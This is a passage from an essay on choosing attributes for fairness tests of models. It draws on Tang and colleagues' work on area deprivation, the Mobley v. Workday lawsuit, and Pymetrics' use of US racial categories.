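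Tang and colleagues compare people with the same sensitive attributes in different places. In California, the median income of Black women is $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In one US healthcare system, white women in poorer areas had their first breast screening over three years later on average than those in richer areas, although the same guideline applied to both. In a simulation, 10,000 screenings in a poorer area detected about 1,367 cancers early, compared with 1,461 using the richer area's pattern of screening ages. Tang and colleagues do not claim that these results prove what causes the differences.

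They also prove that, in a simplified model of college admissions, a racial quota can set a higher admission standard for non-minority applicants from a poor region than for minority applicants from a rich one. The proof assumes that race does not affect academic preparation within a region, which leaves out discrimination inside schools. It also concerns a way to correct unfairness, so it is little help in choosing which features to test.

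A team testing a model can treat a social determinant such as area deprivation as another sensitive attribute, by adding a column for it and comparing approval rates. Tang and colleagues object that a social determinant belongs to a place and not a person, and that the aim should be to find conditions that society can change. That matters to a government deciding where to fund clinics, but the team would be doing the same calculation that Tang and colleagues propose, which compares outcomes across levels of deprivation. Their evidence is a good reason to add the column, since tests by race and sex would miss the difference in screening ages among white women.

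### What affected people add

The people affected by a model may know about a harm that no column in the dataset records. In the credit study described earlier, people without AI training chose more features than experts usually do, but the researchers did not check whether the extra features revealed unfair treatment.

Disputes provide some further evidence. DUO asked for statistics on students' origins only after people had raised concerns about bias. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, saying that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 positions. According to Dunham, he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Of these, New York's required audits cover only race. The court has not decided whether he is right, but his complaint gives other companies a reason to test for all three.

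Consultation can also correct the categories. Pymetrics offered applicants the US government's racial categories, although many applicants lived in India, Britain or Australia. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that these categories may leave out groups that applicants would themselves name. For example, an Indian applicant could have told the company that its form did not ask about caste.
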